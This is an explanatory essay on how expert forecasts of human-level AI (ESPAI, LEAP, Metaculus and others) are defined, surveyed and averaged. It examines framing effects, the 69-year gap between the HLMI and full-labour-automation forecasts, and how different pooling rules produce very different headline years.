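# Averaging Expert Forecasts of When AI Will Reach Human Level

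## The forecasts that get averaged and the argument built on them

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do all, or a large part, of the work people do. Such a machine is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that each forecaster defines differently. Researchers have polled experts about it for more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained until computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Researchers now survey thousands of AI scientists at a time, and a standing panel answers new questions every month. Newspapers and policy papers usually report just one year, such as 2047. That year is a central estimate, a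 single date that stands for a whole set of forecasts.

### From a curve to a year

A timeline forecast gives one person's probability, for each future year, that AI will have reached a stated level by then. On a graph, it is a curve that starts low and never falls, since AI that has reached the level by 2030 has also reached it by 2031. The curve doesn't have to reach 100%. If someone sees a one in five chance that AI never reaches the level, their curve flattens out at 80%.

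*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These three dates are called quantile years, and the 50% year, 2034, is the median. A straight line between the first two points gives about 36% by 2030. The curve is lopsided, because the probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50% and eleven more to reach 75%, and the last 25% has no end date. The blogger attributes part of that last 25% to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". The forecast implies only about a 3% chance that AGI arrives in 2034 itself.

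Surveyors usually collect a few points from each person rather than a whole curve. They either give probabilities and ask for years, or the reverse. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's points and combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates these two steps. People quote the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%.

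### Who gets asked

Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013, approaching 549 people and getting 170 replies. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. People from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the replies. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked "never". The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The averages exclude the seven people who ticked "never" at that level.

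The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) reuses the term HLMI but defines it much more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 survey, the project wrote to every author it could find from six venues and offered $50 for taking part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate among working addresses.

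The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) was kept short by showing each respondent only some of the questions. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was answered by 1,714 people, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 answered a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which asks much the same thing about occupations, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

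*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods and their strategic implications, still cited the 2047 figure in April 2026. AI Impacts asked researchers its questions again in December 2024 and published the answers more than eighteen months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the 50% year has moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

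The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is faster and surveys the same people in repeated waves. The panel includes experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who have done well on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments. Experts take the task fairly seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey over the first three waves.

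Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, but their 50% year was 2047.

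Because of the "if", a person who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and would not reach an unconditional 50% until around 2057 or 2058.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has an AGI question with nearly 2,000 responses and a four-part definition that includes robotic abilities. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median was fifty years away. The review also cites 33 superforecasters who used the same definition in 2022, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median year for a 25% chance of AGI was 2048. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier date from participants in the project's 2025 forecasting survey,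 whose median for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

Individuals, above all the leaders of AI laboratories, also give their views in interviews, but most of what they say falls short of a timeline forecast. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a probability for only one date, a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains the term as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg was still "comfortable" with the number in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

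Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, gives a range of years with no probability attached. His range was five to ten years in January 2026, "2030 plus or minus a year" in May, and two to three years in October, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) renders as 2028 or 2029. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, set the January and May statements side by side. Hassabis also has a higher bar than Legg, requiring a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to inventing a theory like general relativity. Tom's Guide adds that he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously, which is a reason to be careful about treating his dates as plain forecasts.

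Independent researchers' forecasts vary more widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, as having argued for timelines of several decades. It contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031.

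Some researchers think AI has already reached human level. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI exists today. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years.

| Forecast | Date of answers | What has to happen | Central figure | Reported by |
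|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | HLMI, as above | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP Wave 8, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: a commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
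| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI: four conditions, including robotic abilities | 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person or better | Middle answer: in three to five years | Playtech |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
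| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI: all human cognitive capabilities | 2028 or 2029, no probability given | Tom's Guide |

Such a table is easy to reduce to one number. The average of the newer ESPAI figure, the LEAP experts' forecast, the Metaculus forecast, Legg's 2028 and the middle of Hassabis's range is about 2036, a year that is not in the table.

### The argument from the average

People who quote an average year rarely spell out why it should be believed. The reasoning they seem to rely on runs like this:

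1. The forecasts concern the same event.
2. They have a well-defined average.
3. Averaging cancels individual error.
4. The people asked have relevant skill.
5. So the average year is a reasonable thing to expect.
6. So it is a reasonable basis for planning.

The argument assumes that the forecasters are predicting the same event and that their forecasts have a single average. If one person is thinking of a machine that can do every job, including plumbing, and another of a machine that can do office work, they can name different years without disagreeing, and the midpoint between those years doesn't forecast when either machine will arrive. "The average" is also ambiguous, since it could be the mean of everyone's median years, the median of those years, or the year in which the averaged probability curve crosses 50%. Treating these as one average is harmless only if they are close together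 or there is a good reason to prefer one of them.

Averaging forecasts cancels out errors when some people guess too early and others too late by roughly offsetting amounts. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average does too, and asking more people who share that bias won't correct it. The forecasters also need some skill, because the average of guesses unrelated to the truth is also unrelated to it.

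The last two lines of the argument both add assumptions. Expecting human-level AI in the average year assumes that the average of experts' opinions predicts what will happen, and that a single year can stand in for a spread of decades. Planning on that year assumes that a planner mainly needs to know the middle of the distribution, but somebody deciding when to have safeguards ready might care far more about the year by which human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving.

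This reasoning is common in print, though usually only in part. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, an article about the 2023 ESPAI, gives the year in its headline without the probability. "Could" hedges the claim somewhat, but the same respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, so by their estimates it could arrive by then too.

Portfolio's article then applies the estimate to planning, calling the estimated date of arrival a key question because the time that society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems depends on it. That time depends on when the machines actually arrive, so the estimated date can stand in for the arrival date only if the estimate is accurate. This substitution is easy to miss, since the article makes it despite being otherwise careful and warning that such expert estimates are uncertain.

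Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* uses the average forecast to judge the short timelines of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead or own AI companies. It contrasts their timelines with the views of LEAP's experts, who gave a scenario of rapid progress "only a 23% chance". That is a reasonable way to judge whether the executives are probably right, but a planner would still take a chance of nearly one in four seriously.

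A writer for 80,000 Hours combines forecasts more cautiously. After reviewing five groups of forecasters and finding none especially reliable, the writer puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that many experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, while many others expect it to take much longer. This conclusion requires much weaker premises because it doesn't name a single year.

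The argument is appealing, and some of it is sound. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace points out that guessing is unavoidable: "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future". A government that regulates a technology, or hurries it along, has already guessed at its benefits and harms. Grace argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding. This is a strong reason to run the surveys and read them.

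An average also spares readers from choosing between Kokotajlo and Erdil, which most outsiders have no good way to do. Pooled forecasts have a respectable record on near-term political and economic events, as 80,000 Hours notes of Metaculus. The AI Impacts surveys measure opinion, but because they repeat their questions, the latest result is easy to mistake for a measurement of the future. The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2059 in the 2022 wave, then 2047, then 2042.

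Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, write that AI researchers know the technology and its history well but may lack skill in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth". Grace wants readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates, and thinks it is often better to urgently do more dedicated analysis of the issues involved before acting on the exact figures.

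## Whether the forecasts are about the same thing

The average of about 2036 from the table above combines forecasts of several different machines. The targets have similar names, but they differ in how much human work the machine must be able to do, which people it must outperform, whether it needs a body, and how much it may cost.

### The definitions side by side

Müller and Bostrom's definition sets a fairly low bar. A machine has to match "a typical human" at most professions, so it may fail completely at a large minority of them, and it doesn't have to be cheap. "Typical human" is vague, since a typical human can't perform surgery at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the policy research organization RAND, takes the phrase to mean a typical practitioner.

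ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The date is therefore the year in which somebody could build such machines, whether or not anyone uses them. FAOL applies the same test to every occupation.

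LEAP's definition of AGI is more detailed, using a 90th-percentile professional and 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation as its thresholds. It holds the professional's performance at its 2025 level, so the bar doesn't rise as people get better at working with AI. The system must also be commercially available, which excludes systems used only inside a laboratory. But the Forecasting Research Institute describes the target differently in a footnote to its results, as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile, but its requirement to cover "the vast majority" of tasks overall is looser than 90% in every occupation.

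| Target | Work the machine must be able to do | Human standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | A typical human | No limit stated |
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, physical or not | Human workers | Lower than human workers |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation, physical or not | Human workers | Lower than human workers |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Up to five times human labor |

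Metaculus's AGI question consists of four separate conditions, because a forecasting platform needs questions it can eventually settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that concrete conditions are bound to be narrower than the broad idea of AGI. A system could meet all four of Metaculus's conditions and still be unable to do many jobs. Narrower targets are easier to reach, so the dates on such platforms are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

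Some forecasters also give dates for different stages of the same development. RAND's review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing, although according to the review, software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

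Different definitions are therefore a reason for different dates, but they don't explain the dates that people actually give. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would also pass nearly all of LEAP's test, which leaves out physical work, allows failure on one task in ten and permits five times the cost. The main extra requirement is that somebody sells the system. LEAP's AGI should therefore arrive before ESPAI's HLMI, or soon after it. Yet the median answers of LEAP's experts imply an even chance by about 2057, while the latest ESPAI respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. The definitions can't explain why the easier target has the later date. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its members answered in a different year, so the two groups may hold different views.

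### Most tasks and every task

The time between machines doing "most tasks" and "every task" depends on the slowest tasks. Suppose an economy has only ten tasks, and machines learn to do them in 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2033, 2041 and 2070. Machines can do half of the tasks by 2026 and nine by 2041, but they can't do all ten until 2070.

Two people who both know this whole list in advance would give very different answers if one was predicting when machines will do most tasks and the other when they will do every task. The first would say 2027, when machines can do the sixth task, and the second would say 2070. They agree about when machines will be able to do each task, yet the average of their answers is between 2048 and 2049, when machines don't gain any of the abilities on the list.

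If the last task is automated in 2050 or 2170 instead, the date for "every task" moves with it and the other nine dates stay the same. A forecast for the last task therefore gives very little information about the first eight. A labor ministry in this economy would have to deal with seven of the ten tasks being automated by 2030, forty years before HLMI.

A 90% threshold would bring the date in the example forward from 2070 to 2041. But LEAP applies its threshold within every mainly non-physical occupation, so the last occupation to reach it still determines the date.

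Uncertainty pushes the date for "every task" back further. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the ten tasks a 90% chance of being automated by 2040. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all ten by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For a hundred such tasks, it is about 0.003%. Real tasks aren't independent, since one advance in AI often makes many tasks feasible together. If all the tasks were automated at once, the chance would stay at 90%. Anyone forecasting HLMI has to judge how closely the remaining tasks are linked, which is hard to do while filling in a questionnaire.

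The 2023 ESPAI answers suggest that respondents didn't reason this way. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues report forecasts for 39 tasks. Respondents expected most of them within ten years, but gave 17 years for wiring a new house, 22 for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and 27 for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Their combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years. These forecasts can't all be right, because HLMI includes every task and so can't arrive before one of them. But three years is a small discrepancy in forecasts this long, and individual respondents may all have been consistent, since each saw only four of the 39 tasks.

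### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is much larger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of a job they couldn't do. So once HLMI is reached, it seems FAOL has already arrived or is close.

The gap also grows as the probability rises. The two forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037. When Adamczewski recalculated the curves with the survey team's own method, they reached 20% in 2031 and 2051, and 80% in 2110 and 2843.

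The gap appears in more than one year's sample. The 50% years were 75 years apart in 2016 and 104 in 2022, and the figures from December 2024 are still 56 years apart.

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. They also consider that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, and list several differences between the two sets of questions.

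Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain part of the gap between the forecasts. In 2047 the HLMI forecast is 50%, while the FAOL forecast is still below 20%. To explain that whole difference, respondents would have to be very pessimistic, putting the chance of a major disruption to science before 2047 at roughly 60% or more.

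The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. So they had just been thinking about the equivalent of the 2070 task in the example above. Respondents to the HLMI question did no such exercise, and may have had more ordinary tasks in mind. A future survey could test this by asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date.

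The preprint by Grace and colleagues adds two possible misreadings, which the team thought of while testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the question includes an instruction to consider only feasibility.

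The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last count somewhat against the idea about physical work. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Surgeons and laboratory scientists do work with their hands, but if respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, construction or repair jobs would probably rank high, and neither is among the five most common categories.

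It isn't clear which of the two dates better represents what the researchers believe. Grace and colleagues also asked how far respondents' own areas of AI had come toward human level since they began working in them. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But that calculation covers one area of AI at a time, and AI can't do "every task" until the slowest area reaches human level. The FAOL date is also the only one of the two that falls after the dates for all 39 individual tasks, as a date for complete automation should.

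### What happens to the later date

Readers of newspapers and policy papers rarely learn that there are two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but readers of those six articles would not learn from them that the same survey also produced a date for FAOL, 69 years later.

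RAND's review gives both dates but describes one of them incorrectly in a later chapter. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* correctly defines HLMI in expert surveys as machines outperforming humans at every task. The chapter on forecasting methods then describes the 69-year gap as the difference between full automation of labor and machines that match a typical person in most professions. That second definition comes from Müller and Bostrom, and ESPAI respondents never saw it. It makes the gap look reasonable, since machines should be able to do most professions well before they can do all of them. The gap in the actual survey is puzzling because its two questions asked about every task and every occupation.

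The summary also states that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions rule this out, and the survey team suspected that some respondents had misread the question this way. If professional analysts can make this mistake with the paper in front of them, some respondents probably did too. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND reports that its researchers repeatedly had to correct the drafts for conflating distinct concepts. They seem to have missed these two cases. The errors don't affect the review's broader advice to avoid relying on a single date.

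### The same target in two formats

Wording affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how probable HLMI was by each of three dates. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so they should produce the same forecast.

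They don't. Adamczewski lists the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Among the people who supplied years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among the people who supplied probabilities, the median for 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. From 2023, that is the difference between 2043 and 2063. (The last date in the HLMI question is 40 years away, and not 50 as in the other questions, because of a mistake in an early survey that the team kept for consistency.)

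The survey team fitted curves to the answers and pooled them, a step discussed in the next section. The resulting 50% point was 17 years away in one format and 34 years away in the other.

The effect also appears for nearer, more ordinary events, such as the full automation of the retail salesperson's job. Among respondents who were given the year 2043, the median estimate of the chance that this would happen by then was 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, an answer of 2043 would have been more pessimistic than about 85% of the answers.

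The team assigned the formats at random, so the two halves should have held similar views on average. The difference must come from the questions. A possible reason is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that the event will almost certainly happen, whereas a list of dates makes it easy to enter a low number for each. The survey can't confirm this, and Grace and colleagues state in the preprint that they don't know whether either format is more accurate. They give the two equal weight. The published year of 2047 is therefore a compromise between one half's answer of about 2040 and the other's of about 2057.

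Changes over time are easier to trust, because the team asks the questions in the same way each time. In 2023, even the question format that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. AI researchers did come to expect faster progress over those fourteen months, even if the dates themselves are unreliable.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

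LEAP's panelists sometimes forecast each other's opinions instead of events. In the eighth wave, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This is reasonable because nobody can score a forecast of AGI until somebody decides whether it has arrived, and a majority of experts is a sensible judge.

But people can agree that AGI has arrived at a different time from when it actually arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2040. The Institute plans to run the surveys only through 2028, so the vote may never take place for most of the years in question. In its heading, the Institute presents the answers as forecasts of when AGI itself will arrive.

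An earlier question caused a more serious mistake. In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The Institute asked them what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first LEAP report, published that November, presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

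A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, so two panelists can both answer 23% and still disagree about how likely truly rapid progress is. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that no one will, and answers with the expected share, which is also 23%.

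Readers pointed out the problem, and in early December 2025 the Institute corrected the report. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Gizmodo contrasted the timelines of AI executives with the uncorrected version of this number, "only a 23% chance," which can't show how likely LEAP's experts think the executives are to be right.

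The correction can't recover what the panelists meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted misunderstanding the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress without noticing that the question was about votes. The panelists also had to pick the "best match" from three descriptions and couldn't reject them all, so somebody who expected much less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose the slow one. The mistake concerned one question out of eighteen, and the Institute fairly points out that its broader findings rest on many others, but this question was the closest to what most readers want to know.

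### Disagreement or no settled forecast

Answers may vary this much because experts hold firm but different views about when human-level AI will arrive, or because many of them have no settled view and produce a number only when surveyed. An average of firm views at least summarizes what the group believes, but if people make up their numbers on the spot, the average partly reflects the questionnaire.

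There is good evidence that experts really disagree. Answers vary widely even among people who saw the same question in the same format. In Adamczewski's table, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI will have a 50% chance of arriving range from 7 to 50 years, a wider range than the difference between the two formats. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues analyze, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, which wouldn't happen if the answers were pure noise. RAND's review adds that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

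The evidence for unsettled views is at least as strong. Respondents were randomly assigned to question formats, so differences between people can't explain the difference between formats. Only 7.6% of the ESPAI respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would be developed, and the team estimates that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Around 200 of some 2,750 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although the probability that something has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later year. Some of these answers may be typing errors.

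Grace and colleagues themselves conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording change the answers this much, even the combined answer to any one question is probably not an accurate guide.

The best way to separate the two readings would be to question the same people twice. ESPAI can't do this for its two formats because each respondent gets only one of them. LEAP comes closer, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists the same question in the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart. The question was how AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved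 further up and 11% moved further down.

So these panelists do have views that last for months, but the test was easy to pass. The average answers were all close to level 8, where a change of one level is a large step, about the difference between electricity and agriculture. The wording was also the same both times, and people who answer the same question consistently can still answer a reworded one differently. LEAP's panelists also signed up to forecast regularly, and they may have more settled views than researchers who answer one survey for $50.

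The most plausible account combines the two readings. Many researchers seem to have a lasting sense that human-level AI is fairly near or fairly far, but no particular number of years in mind. When asked for a number in a survey, they work one out from that sense and whatever the question has just brought to mind. Their answers are therefore informative about who expects AI sooner and whether the group's expectations are shifting, but much less so about whether it will arrive in 2047 or 2116.

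### Whether to pool the wordings

Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable", but argues for combining the answers anyway. He thinks separate results should remain available, but that a survey has to be summarized to be useful, and that scientists routinely combine things that are similar in some ways and different in others. He also points out that the usual practice is inconsistent, because the survey team keeps HLMI and FAOL separate but merges the two question formats, which also produce very different answers. Anyone who objects on principle to pooling across wordings would have to separate the formats too, which would leave four forecasts.

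He also argues, on practical grounds, that one headline number will spread whatever the survey team does, and that publishing two lets readers choose the one that suits them. The six articles that cite only HLMI support this argument. He therefore combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Some of the change comes from his method of combining individual forecasts, which differs from the survey team's. He would rather people quote the 20% and 80% years than the 50% year, and is only moderately confident that merging HLMI and FAOL is an improvement.

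One argument for keeping the two forecasts apart is that nobody was asked the combined question. If some respondents took FAOL to include adoption by employers, the pooled year mixes a date for an invention with a date for an economic change, and doesn't describe either. The equal weights are also arbitrary. Adding a third wording, about "jobs" or "skills", would shift the result even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Reporting only the pooled year, 2073, also hides the gap of about seventy years between the answers to the two wordings, which is the best available warning of how unreliable the numbers are.

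Pooling is easier to defend for the two question formats than for HLMI and FAOL. The formats share a definition, so any difference between their results is error. Since there is no way to tell which format is better, pooling them is reasonable as long as the survey team publishes both results alongside the average. HLMI and FAOL may mean different things to respondents, and nobody yet knows how different. Until that is known, anyone who quotes the HLMI forecast of 2047 should give the FAOL forecast of 2116 in the same sentence.

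## The different ways to average forecasts and how far apart they land

There is more than one way to average experts' forecasts, even when the experts agree on exactly what they are predicting. Suppose three experts name 2030, 2045 and 2300 as the years by which they give human-level AI a 50% chance. The mean of their dates is 2125, which is 80 years later than the median, or middle date, of 2045. A journalist could report either as the year experts expect.

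### The mean of the dates

The mean depends mostly on the most distant answer. If the third expert says 3000 instead of 2300, the mean moves to 2358 and the median stays at 2045. If the third expert says "never", there is no mean, because "never" isn't a number. The median is still 2045, because "never" ranks after every date. A surveyor could calculate a mean by leaving out everyone who says "never", but it would describe only the people who expect AI to reach human level.

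Real answers are just as lopsided. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from the 2023 ESPAI. People asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. Roughly 860 people answered in this format, so a single answer of "a million years" would account for nearly all of that mean.

For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues had replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years, and three such entries among fewer than 400 answers would produce a mean of about this size. The mean therefore reflects how the survey team coded a few sceptics' answers. The team reports that its results don't depend on the replacement figure. That makes sense, because it averages probabilities instead of dates, and a forecast of 100 million years implies practically no chance of FAOL this century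 or next.

The mean can be undefined for one person's forecast too. A mean arrival date is the sum of all possible years, each multiplied by its probability, and even a 1% chance of "never" makes that sum undefined. Someone who talks about a "ten-year timeline" may mean the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives, which ignores how likely arrival is. This average is 2035 for a person who gives 2030 and 2040 a 50% chance each, and also for a person who gives each of those years a 5% chance and "never" the remaining 90%.

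### Vertical and horizontal averaging

A whole forecast can be drawn as a curve, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. Adamczewski distinguishes vertical from horizontal methods of averaging these curves. In vertical averaging, an analyst picks a year and averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to arrival by then. In horizontal averaging, the analyst picks a probability and averages the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it. Repeating either procedure across the graph produces a pooled curve.

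Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by year t, and Qᵢ(p) the year in which that forecaster's probability reaches p. For n forecasters, the four main rules are:

| Rule | Direction | Formula | Pool of 80%, 30% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Vertical | [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n | 37% |
| Median | Either | The middle value of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Vertical | O / (1 + O), where O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and oᵢ = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)) | About 21% |
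| Quantile averaging | Horizontal | [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n | Needs years, not probabilities |

The last column uses a hypothetical example in which three forecasters give human-level AI an 80%, 30% and 1% chance of arriving by 2040. The linear pool is the ordinary mean of these probabilities. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives 4, 0.43 and 0.0101. The product of these odds is 0.0173, and its cube root is 0.259, which converts back to a probability of about 21%.

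These rules differ mainly in how much the sceptic's forecast affects the result. If that forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls by less than half a percentage point and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 11%.

Quantile averaging at the 50% level takes the mean of the experts' 50% dates, so it gives 2125 for the three experts above. It gives no date if even one expert never reaches 50%.

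Vertical and horizontal averaging can also turn the same disagreement into very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, another is sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2080, and each thinks all the years in their own range are equally likely. Vertical averaging, or the linear pool, gives each range a 50% chance and the two decades between them no chance. Horizontal averaging, or quantile averaging, averages the two start dates and the two end dates. The resulting forecast gives a 100% chance of arrival between 2045 and 2060, a period both forecasters ruled out.

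*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same effect with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve between the original two.

The linear pool also has trouble with a group this divided. Its curve reaches 50% in 2040 and stays flat until 2060, so giving the second forecaster even slightly more weight than the first moves the 50% year by two decades.

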